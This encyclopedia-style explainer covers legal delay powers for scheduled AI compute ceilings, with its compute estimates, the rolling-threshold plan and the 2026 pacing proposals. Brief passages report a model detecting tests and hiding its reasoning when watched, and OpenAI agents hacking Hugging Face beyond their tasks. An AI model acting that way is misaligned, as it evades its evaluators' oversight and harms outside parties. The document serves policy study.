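# Powers to Pause or Delay Scheduled AI Scaling Thresholds

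## What a scaling schedule is and what it means to delay one

In AI policy, a scaling schedule is a published timetable on which a legal limit on the size or capability of AI models rises in steps. Developers may train models up to this year's limit and know in advance what next year's will be. A delay power is the legal authority to postpone one of those steps without repealing the timetable. The schedule is meant to make more capable AI arrive at a rate society can prepare for, and the delay power is meant for holding back the next step if preparation has fallen behind.

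No government appears to have enacted such a schedule for AI, though researchers, companies and legislators have proposed similar arrangements. Laws in other fields, from car emissions to minimum wages, have long included dated steps that an official could postpone.

### Measuring the size of a model

Most proposals measure models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as one multiplication. FLOP measures a total rather than a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) use the example of the A100, a widely used Nvidia chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second. At full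 speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Ten thousand of them would need about five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^26, two numbers that recur in legislation.

Regulators count operations because the count roughly tracks what a model can do. Researchers have found that a model's loss, the error in its predictions, falls predictably as training compute increases, along with data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). These relationships are known as scaling laws, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler argue that risk rises with capability. A model that can find software flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders, and people rely more heavily on capable models, so a failure can do more harm.

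Compute is also a practical measure for regulators to use. A developer can estimate it before training starts, which is when a limit on training has to apply. Outside parties such as cloud providers can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a limit usually gives up some of the capability that worried the regulator. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

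Training compute is still a loose proxy for capability. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but particular skills can improve in jumps. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP (some researchers think such jumps come from how the tests are scored). Improvements made after the main training run can add as much capability as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in compute, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. Better algorithms also have an effect equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months, according to estimates in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, so a fixed number of FLOP yields more capability each year. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, corrects for this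 but is much harder to measure.

Capability evaluations measure risk more directly than a FLOP count does. Testers give a model tasks and record whether it can, for example, break into a computer network or carry out AI research without help. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter and then evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs. Under a scaling schedule, a regulator deciding whether to allow the next size of model has test results only from the current one.

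### Ceilings and reporting thresholds

A ceiling is a level of compute or capability above which the law temporarily forbids training or use. A reporting threshold is a level above which a developer must meet certain duties, such as testing the model or notifying an authority, and may then proceed. People often confuse the two because both are expressed in FLOP. A scaling schedule needs a ceiling, but the compute figures in current European and US legislation are reporting thresholds.

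Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as posing systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The rules don't prevent anyone from training a larger model, but they require the provider to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may contest the classification by showing that the model's actual capabilities do not warrant it (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), and the Commission can amend the threshold.

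The American state laws use a figure ten times higher. California's statute, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with such a model and annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. New York's RAISE Act originally covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million in compute, but the final version adopts California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE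 Act)* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes it, imposes similar duties to disclose information, document risks and report incidents.

Neither state's threshold rises on a schedule. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but the legislature doesn't have to follow the recommendation. President Biden's 2023 executive order set an earlier federal threshold, also at 10^26, above which developers had to notify the government. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

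These figures do not act as ceilings, since existing models already exceed them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that by April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26. They forecast that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26 (90% confidence intervals). They also consider a threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it captures a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would help an agency plan its staffing. But this threshold could not work as a ceiling, because developers would raise it with each record-breaking run.

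### The parts of a delay power

Suppose a law caps training compute at 10^27 FLOP in 2028 and quadruples the cap every January. (The figures are invented, though developers have been increasing training compute by close to fourfold a year.) If something goes wrong with the current models in late 2028 and people ask to delay the January 2029 increase, what happens next depends on a few clauses drafted years earlier.

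One clause names the holder of the power, which could be an agency, a minister, the legislature itself or a body under a treaty. Another sets the trigger, the condition under which the holder may delay or, in a stricter version, must delay. The wording of the trigger matters a great deal when the evidence is poor. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that outside researchers tested Astra, an OpenAI model. Astra detected that it was in a test about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. A trigger that reads "if testers find the model dangerous" would not have fired in a case like that. A trigger that fires when there is no safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably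 safe in a stated use, would have fired, because nobody could have supplied one.

The default is what happens if the holder does nothing by the scheduled date. Either the ceiling rises unless someone blocks it, or it stays where it is until someone approves the rise. Under the second arrangement, an agency with too few staff or no director delays the step by failing to meet. The other terms include the length of a single delay and the use limit, which caps how many delays the holder may order or how long they may last in total. A long-stop date goes further by fixing the day the step takes effect, whatever the conditions.

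The last clause concerns the steps after the delayed one, and a drafter could easily leave it out. Under a shift rule, every later step moves back by the same length of time. Under a catch-up rule, the schedule returns at once to its original path, and the postponed steps arrive together. If the regulator in the example delays the January 2029 step by twelve months, the ceilings run as follows, in units of 10^27 FLOP:

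| From January | No delay | Shift rule | Catch-up rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2029 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2030 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 2031 | 64 | 16 | 64 |

With catch-up, the ceiling jumps sixteenfold in a single day in January 2030, although the schedule was meant to raise it no more than fourfold at once. The delay allows another year of preparation but makes the next step much bigger. With shift, the jumps keep their planned size, but developers stay a year behind the original path for as long as the schedule lasts, so they have more reason to fight the first delay.

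Capability can keep rising during a delay even if the compute ceiling stays fixed, because algorithms improve. If they improve at the pace mentioned above, doubling the value of compute every nine months, then after a twelve-month delay a training run at the old limit would match one about 2.5 times as large at the start of the delay. To prevent this, a regulator would have to lower the FLOP figure, or define the ceiling in effective compute and accept disputes over how to measure it.

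Companies can also postpone training runs with hardly any of these parts in place. In November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, to January 2027, as Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and it will wait longer if it judges in January that the improvements fall short. Anthropic holds the power to delay, decides whether the condition is met, and faces no limit on its use of that power.

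### Which way a schedule runs

Each step in an AI scaling schedule removes a restriction, so delaying a step keeps the restriction in place. Delay is therefore the cautious choice, and developers bear most of the burden because they have to put plans on hold and lose sales. They may also lose ground to competitors the law doesn't cover. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones. It suggests that the lead would probably survive limits on compute or on automated research, partly because Chinese companies learn so much from American models that they would slow down too. This is one analyst's estimate, and developers can be expected to dispute it, since a twelve-month delay sounds reckless when the lead is about half that long.

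Most regulatory schedules are tightening schedules. For example, emission limits for cars get stricter from a given model year, a minimum wage goes up each January, or a fuel quota grows. Each step adds a burden, so a delay relieves industry and harms the people the rule was meant to protect, such as those who breathe the air. Loosening schedules also exist outside AI, such as plans to lift a lockdown in stages or phase out limits on migrant workers, but they are less common.

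Whether a schedule tightens or loosens limits determines who asks for a delay, and it can reverse the effect of a clause. A long-stop date in a clean-air law protects the public, because carmakers cannot put off the standard forever. In an AI scaling schedule, the same clause protects developers, because the ceiling will rise on that date even if no one has shown that larger models are safe. Similarly, a default that each step takes effect unless the agency acts is strict for car exhausts but lax for AI. Precedents from tightening schedules are therefore of limited use for a rising ceiling until this reversal is taken into account.

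### Fixed dates and new evidence

The steps in a scaling schedule are set years ahead, based on guesses about how dangerous models of a given size will be. If nobody can delay the steps, they take effect on the planned dates even if new evidence shows that the guesses were badly wrong. But if officials can delay them freely, the schedule doesn't bind anyone. A developer cannot plan a data centre around a step that may never come, and it has little reason to do expensive safety work to earn a step that an official can withhold anyway. Whether governments can bind themselves is an old problem in economics and political theory, and AI makes it harder because the evidence changes so quickly.

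That became a practical matter in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter on the prospect that AI systems will soon automate AI research. They saw a real risk that capabilities would then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. An early count listed 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By 4 August the number had passed 1,300, according to US congressman Josh Gottheimer in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

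One reason for going to the government was that no company could slow down alone without losing ground to competitors, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Another was that an internal OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that same month. Officials were already holding models back case by case. Fortune (2026) describes a suspension of several weeks for two Anthropic models under export controls, and a forced delay to the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Those interventions followed no timetable and concerned the use and release of finished models. ChinaTalk points out that holding back a release does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the company.

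The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown and contains no schedule. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed that the request was to prepare mechanisms for later use, and he thinks this restraint is why so many people signed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording far too soft. More specific ideas followed within weeks. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a cap on the capability of models that companies may use to automate AI research, which could rise over time. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

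People who signed the same letter want different things from a delay. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy promised to fight any permanent pause and "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates to proceed", in a statement that thezvi reprints. A delay power with no limit on how often it can be used and no long-stop date would allow the slowdown or ban Carroll describes, which is what viemccoy fears. A long-stop date would address that fear, but a developer with no safety case would then know exactly how long it had to wait.

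## A yearly compute ceiling that waits for an approved model

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a blog post by a writer who goes by the name Larks, is one of the more complete outlines of a scaling schedule. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The post was published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 January 2025 and also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss ideas. The plan would put every frontier AI company on one timetable for training, testing and approval. Larks wanted to keep most of the economic benefit of competition while giving safety researchers the time to think that a pause would bring. No government has taken up the plan. When a reader replied that the hard part was political will, Larks agreed but said that people kept asking what to push for and that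 this was something concrete.

### The regulator's year

A company that wants to train a cutting-edge model first files a plan with the regulator, describing how it expects the model to behave and the conditions under which it will halt the run. On 1 January the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run, and companies with registered plans may start. The regulator treats all models submitted by 30 June as arriving together, and takes later ones in order of submission. It then has six months to test them, using evaluations that it updates continually and may keep partly secret. Other companies get limited access and can try to show that a rival's model is unsafe, perhaps because of a fault they have already fixed in their own. On 31 December the regulator approves for sale the models that behaved as expected and showed no evidence of deception, misalignment (pursuing aims their developers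 did not intend) or other unsafe behaviour.

Because the deadline is shared, a company that finishes training in February gains nothing over one that finishes in June, so it should have less reason to rush or cut corners. Once a model is approved, the regulator has little control over how people use it, much as American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions it wasn't approved to treat. Anyone may train models without oversight if they are two to three generations behind the newest.

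Larks relies mainly on access to the American market for enforcement. Frontier training runs are expensive, and few companies would pay to train a model they could not sell in the US, just as drug companies abandon products that the US Food and Drug Administration would not approve. The threat of losing US sales is weaker against a company that wants a model only for its own research.

The plan also assumes that evaluations designed around one generation of models will still work well on the next. Larks therefore wants nobody to train the next size until researchers have studied the current one. If the ceiling rises every January, however, approval comes on 31 December and the next step follows a day later, so researchers study the approved models during the same year in which companies train their successors. Their findings can improve the tests that those successors face from July, but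 they come too late to affect the decision to allow that training. A two-year cycle would fix this, and Larks leaves the pace of the calendar open.

### A delay with no last day

If no model of the current size has been approved, the next increase in the ceiling is delayed until one is. The delay is automatic, so nobody has to order it or vote on it. The regulator controls it only indirectly, through its decisions on individual models.

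One approved model from any company lifts the ceiling for every company, including those whose own models have just failed. The trigger therefore shows only that at least one developer can make a model of this size that passes the tests, even if the others may be far from doing so. Pre-registration partly compensates for this, since each company must still file a plan for its next run, but the post doesn't say whether the regulator could reject a plan from a company with a bad record.

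The plan has no use limit and no long-stop date, so a step could wait a month or twenty years. Larks reassures developers that the worst outcome is "delay rather than indefinite blackballing", because old models eventually escape regulation. This is true for a company only if other companies' models pass, since the ceiling then keeps rising and the failed model is soon two generations old. If every model fails, the ceiling stops rising and no new generation begins, so the failed models never become old enough to escape.

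The post also does not specify what happens after a delay. If the first approval comes in March, the ceiling might rise immediately or only on the following 1 January, and later increases might move back or keep their original dates.

### A ceiling that rises every day

*Compute Thresholds*, a 2023 LessWrong proposal, sets two compute limits that rise slightly every day on a published schedule, to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities when a pause ends. State or international inspectors must supervise any training run above the lower limit, the "Frontier threshold". They may pause the run if they see the model becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, and the developer can appeal. The higher limit, the "Horizon threshold", is a ceiling because the law forbids runs above it by default. A ceiling that quadrupled each year would rise by about 0.38% a day.

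Smaller steps make it more likely that tests built on existing models will still work on the next ones. But a continuously rising ceiling loses some advantages of the yearly round. Models no longer come up for testing side by side, and companies once again have a reason to train quickly, because a model starts to go out of date the day it is finished.

Under the proposal, a neutral international board of experts can delay scaling by voting to lower both limits when someone discovers a way to get more capability from the same compute. The procedure is meant to be formal but very fast. For example, if a discovery tripled the value of compute, the board could cut the ceiling to a third. If the ceiling then kept rising fourfold a year from its new level, it would take about nine and a half months to return to the old one. The board can lower the limits as often as it likes. It can also let a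 single run exceed the ceiling, but only if a supermajority of its members finds the safety case convincing and every country in the agreement consents.

If Larks's regulator approves nothing, the ceiling stays where it is, whereas under the other plan the ceiling keeps rising when the expert board cannot agree, even if new algorithms have made it far too high.

### What a twelve-month delay holds back

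In the earlier example of a ceiling that quadruples each January, a one-year delay ends with the ceiling rising from 10^27 FLOP to 4 × 10^27 under the shift rule or 16 × 10^27 under the catch-up rule. Postponed increases accumulate under the catch-up rule, as cuts to Medicare fees did when the US Congress kept postponing them. These figures cover only the number of operations, and developers will also have spent the year finding better ways to use them.

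Effective compute takes those improvements into account. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an early use of the idea, combined growth in hardware and spending with gains from better algorithms. It estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018.

Suppose efficiency triples every year. On schedule, effective compute at the ceiling grows twelvefold in a year (4 × 3). During the delay it still triples. Because the two gains multiply, the way to separate their contributions is to take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. The share of growth that the delay stops is then

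log 4 / (log 4 + log 3) ≈ 0.56,

or about 56%. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the share falls to about 44%.

Under the shift rule, the ceiling stays permanently at a quarter of its original path. When effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a factor of four equals 6.7 months of growth, so a twelve-month delay puts developers that far behind. Under the catch-up rule, they end up with no lag. In January 2030, just before the delayed step, effective compute is 9 times its level two years earlier. The step raises it to 36 times that level under the shift rule and 144 times under the catch-up rule.

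| Efficiency gain per year | Growth on schedule | Growth during the delay | Share stopped | Lasting lag under the shift rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 2× | 67% | 8.0 months |
| 3× | 12× | 3× | 56% | 6.7 months |
| 6× | 24× | 6× | 44% | 5.2 months |
| 10× | 40× | 10× | 38% | 4.5 months |
| 50× | 200× | 50× | 26% | 3.1 months |

### How fast algorithms improve

A regulator would need to know which row of this table applies, but nobody can currently say with much confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times a year, alongside growth of about five times a year in the training compute of the largest models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates between roughly three and four times a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

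Other estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published the same month, Anson Ho put the rate at around ten times a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between two and fifty. He added that he might give a different answer on another day. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about ten. It described the method as "quite unreliable".

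The range is so wide partly because companies often don't publish how much compute they used, so researchers fit trend lines to a handful of models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would multiply efficiency by about 244 million in a year.

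Some of the highest figures also measure something that matters less under a ceiling. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls after the first model reaches it. Later models can need less compute partly because of distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a bigger one. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, but as Epoch AI points out, it doesn't let developers go beyond what the largest models can already do. If the law stops everyone from training a larger model, there is no larger model to distill. A rate of sixty times a year is therefore probably too high for the example, although it is a serious problem for any rule meant to keep today's capabilities from small groups.

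Another reason a ceiling may hold back more than the table suggests is that some improvements save a larger share of compute in bigger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains (in logarithms, at 2023 levels of compute) to a single change, the move from an older type of network called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. So some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may come from using one old idea in bigger runs, and that part would stop if runs stopped growing.

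Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the same paper to estimate the size of this effect. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled only about every 13 months. At those rates, effective compute in the example would grow about thirteenfold in a normal year and less than twofold in a delayed one, so the delay would stop about three quarters of the growth, measured in doublings.

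That figure is uncertain because the calculation fixes compute at a billionth of the ceiling in the example, and the original experiments were also small, with results extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. Better training data may also explain much of the progress, and it might help without larger runs. Epoch AI notes that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A twelve-month delay in the example probably stops between a third and three quarters of the growth, which is too wide a range for a regulator to set the length of a delay precisely.

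*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* does nothing directly about progress below the ceiling, and a LessWrong reader objected to this. Larks accepted the point but doubted that regulators could do better. They can count compute and run existing tests, but Larks did not trust them to recognise a new algorithmic advance. Algorithms also have no natural unit like FLOP that a law could cap. This is a fair criticism of the expert board in *Compute Thresholds*, which must recognise such advances quickly. But without such a board, better algorithms allow more capable models each year even when the regulator has frozen the compute ceiling.

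Preventing algorithmic progress while compute grows may be even harder. Forethought argues that larger runs make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice, because at that scale even a crude version of a good idea beats the old method by a wide margin. Researchers would therefore tend to find new algorithms each time the ceiling rose.

### Getting more out of a permitted model

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or give it more computing power each time it answers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute several of these techniques save. The paper is about reporting thresholds, but the same techniques would also weaken a ceiling.

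Reusing an existing model, for example by distillation, can cut the compute needed for a new one by up to about ten times. Enlarging a small trained model instead of starting from scratch saves 20% to 76% of the compute. The biggest savings in training compute come from using more inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it answers. Raising inference compute to 100 to 1,000 times its most economical level usually makes up for about a hundredfold cut in training compute. If the ceiling rises fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes more than three yearly steps, so a company that used that much more inference compute could, on these numbers, get the performance of a model it would not be allowed to train for another three years.

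It would have to pay that cost again for every answer, so it could not offer this performance to millions of customers. It might well pay the cost for a few valuable uses, such as its own AI research. The savings are also rough estimates, since most of the experiments behind them were done for other purposes.

*Compute Thresholds* has a counting rule that blocks some of these routes. The compute for a new run includes everything in its history back to September 2021: the model it started from, the model before that, and any model that generated its training data. A company could not stay under the limit by splitting one large run into several small ones, or by distilling a large model and counting only the small one. It is less clear how the rule would treat a finished model that uses a lot of compute across thousands of separate queries.

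Larks lists inference and post-training among the plan's unsolved problems and asks whether approval should cover how a company runs a model as well as the model itself. If it did, the regulator would have to review a model again whenever its developer gave it more time to run before answering or connected it to new tools. That would be hard to reconcile with the promise to leave approved models mostly alone.

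### Stockpiled chips

A common argument against pausing AI is that chips would keep improving and accumulating during the pause. When it ended, developers could immediately train much larger models, and capabilities would jump. This is called compute overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to, and suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute.

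The stockpile could grow fast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips (the rate at which they can move data) has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. Epoch AI also reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. *Our latest work* also reports that final training runs account for only a minority of what companies spend on computing for research and development. A delay would therefore leave companies with plenty of hardware for inference and experiments, unless the law also capped research compute, as some later proposals do.

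Larks answers that the plan avoids overhang because a new maximum applies as soon as each small pause ends. This is right only under the shift rule, which the post never states. After a year's delay, developers may own four times as many chips as they had planned to use, but the shift rule keeps the next ceiling at 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The extra chips let them finish the run in a quarter of the time, or make several attempts before the June deadline, but they can't make the run larger. Under the catch-up rule, the ceiling goes straight to 16 × 10^27 FLOP, and developers already have the hardware to use it.

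It is uncertain how much developers would catch up without a ceiling. *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that a lab that stopped making larger runs would later end up "somewhere in the middle" between resuming its old rate of growth and returning to where it would have been. The historical evidence is also inconclusive. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies that had leapt forward in this way after a pause and found no clear case. A long delay would probably also slow the growth of the stockpile, since chipmakers plan production around expected sales.

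Catching up doesn't always increase the danger, either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that stops at one level of capability for a fixed number of months. If compute isn't growing and nobody learns anything useful, the pause only adds risk, because people are exposed to the current model for longer. If compute is growing, the lab restarts with more of it and spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels, which can more than make up for the risk added during the pause. In the paper's worked case, a pause that begins before about month 13 lowers total risk and a later one raises it.

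The result assumes that the danger of moving up a level rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, for instance because developers in a hurry skip checks, catching up can add risk, which is the usual worry about overhang. The shift rule prevents most of the catching up. This avoids the rush but also gives up the benefit of passing quickly through dangerous levels, so the rule's value depends more on what researchers learn during the delay.

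### A regulator that never approves

Another LessWrong reader expected the regulator to impose "a de-facto unlimited pause" as models approached superintelligence, since any model that capable would be at least somewhat dangerous. The plan gives the regulator no incentive to avoid such a pause. Officials who approve a model that later causes a disaster will take the blame, while the benefits of a model they refused are hard to see.

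Larks proposes several ways to restrain the regulator. The law would define what the regulator may evaluate, so that it could not, for example, judge a model's political views. Its staff would have to sell their AI investments and wait before taking jobs in the industry. The regulator would have to answer on time, and its governance might follow that of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Larks also hopes that a published timetable and a record of approvals will make a temporary pause less likely to become permanent.

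These measures would help against bias and slowness, but not if the regulator examined every model fairly and on time and still refused them all. The plan would then permit an indefinite halt, which contradicts one of Larks's premises, that stopping AI development indefinitely is unacceptable. A long-stop date, after which the ceiling would rise even without an approved model, would remove the contradiction. But the ceiling would then rise after every model of the current size had failed, and those failures would give little reason to think that larger models would be safe.

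The regulator could also make the opposite mistake. Because the plan approves models that show no evidence of unsafe behaviour, a regulator with weak tests could pass a dangerous model. One approval lifts the ceiling for everyone, so a single error would let the whole industry scale up. Requiring approved models from two or three different companies would make this less likely but would cause more frequent delays.

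Larks left open whether the regulator should be able to adjust the thresholds with notice. With that power, it could allow part of a scheduled increase rather than all or none of it. After a round of near misses, for example, it could raise the ceiling from 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Developers could then use somewhat more compute to fix the faults, and testers would examine models only slightly larger than the ones they already know.

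## Waiting periods, capability checkpoints and compute caps proposed in 2026

Larks's plan and *Compute Thresholds* both limit the size of training runs. Most proposals that followed the Pacing the Frontier letter in 2026 instead address recursive self-improvement, in which a company's models do part of the work of designing and training their successors. If each generation does that work faster, the company can make large gains without exceeding a limit on any single run.

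Supporters call the general aim "pacing". On 18 November, the policy writer Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what the word meant in practice, and warned that policymakers would turn to a flawed version unless someone worked out a better one first. By the end of the month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had each proposed a version, and the AI Futures Project had added to the list it began in August.

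### Amodei's checkpoints and waiting period

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting capabilities to advance more slowly. Progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build other models. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked targets nobody had asked them to hack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent the time on alignment.

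He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

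In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a law to go with this plan. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would also examine the models. The government could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

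The law would also contain checkpoints. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei's call for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. Such a checkpoint is a ceiling with no set end date, lifted only when the developer shows that its safeguards are good enough. Under Larks's plan, one approved model raises the ceiling for the whole industry, whereas Amodei's wording suggests that each developer would have to pass a checkpoint with its own model.

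The most specific part of the outline is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. After training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could not use it to improve future frontier models during that time. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It is meant to keep the cycle of models improving models from running out of control, and to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next one.

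Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days and always does its research with the best model the law permits. With no waiting period, the model it uses is between 0 and 120 days old. With a 90-day wait, the model is between 90 and 210 days old. The wait does not stop the company from training models of any size or selling them, so customers might use a new model before the company's own researchers do.

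The proposal's delay power is a "qualified agency's" ability to lengthen the wait. The default favours developers, because each wait expires if the agency does nothing. Amodei would let the agency increase the wait "substantially", but the sentence that proposes this sets no maximum or precondition. An agency that kept adding time could turn the wait into a ban on using new models for research. It is also unclear whether the agency could lengthen the wait for a single model or would have to do so for everyone. Delaying one company's model could make that company lose its lead, whereas a general extension would leave competitors in roughly the same positions.

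The words "significantly greater" will also need a careful definition. Companies often improve a model in small steps, and a developer could claim that no single step was significant. Drafters could close this loophole by requiring that each new version be compared with the last model that completed its waiting period, so that small gains add up.

### Anthropic's own version

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety research is exempt.

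Anthropic separately postponed a training run to January. WPXI reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse.

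Shortly before the delay, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI reports that they estimated the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the speedup came from AI's own help. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

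### How much time the waits would buy

The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He used the group's forecasting model to estimate how long each measure would delay two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

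| Measure | Assumption | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Applies from January 2027, to every small improvement in a model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days | Stays in place throughout the period of rapid improvement | About 2 weeks and about 4 weeks respectively |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

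The wait delays the later milestone more because its effect builds up. While people still do most of the research, going without the newest model for two or three months slows progress relatively little. Once AI does most of the research, each generation starts its work late, which also delays the generation it helps to build.

During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can keep using the company's computers to run experiments and improve their methods, so a run that begins in January can produce a better model than one begun in November would have. This helps explain why the figure for pretraining looks surprisingly small, though Lifland thinks it is a slight underestimate.

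All of these numbers are medians from wide distributions, and they come from a group that wants AI to slow down. The estimate for the 60 to 90 day wait generously assumes that Congress will pass a law by January, which is very unlikely, and that the rule will cover small improvements, which it might not. A rule that only one company follows delays a milestone only if that company would have reached it first. Even with the generous assumptions, the wait yields two to five months, whereas Amodei's September essay had hoped for an extra year or two, so the checkpoints would have to supply the rest.

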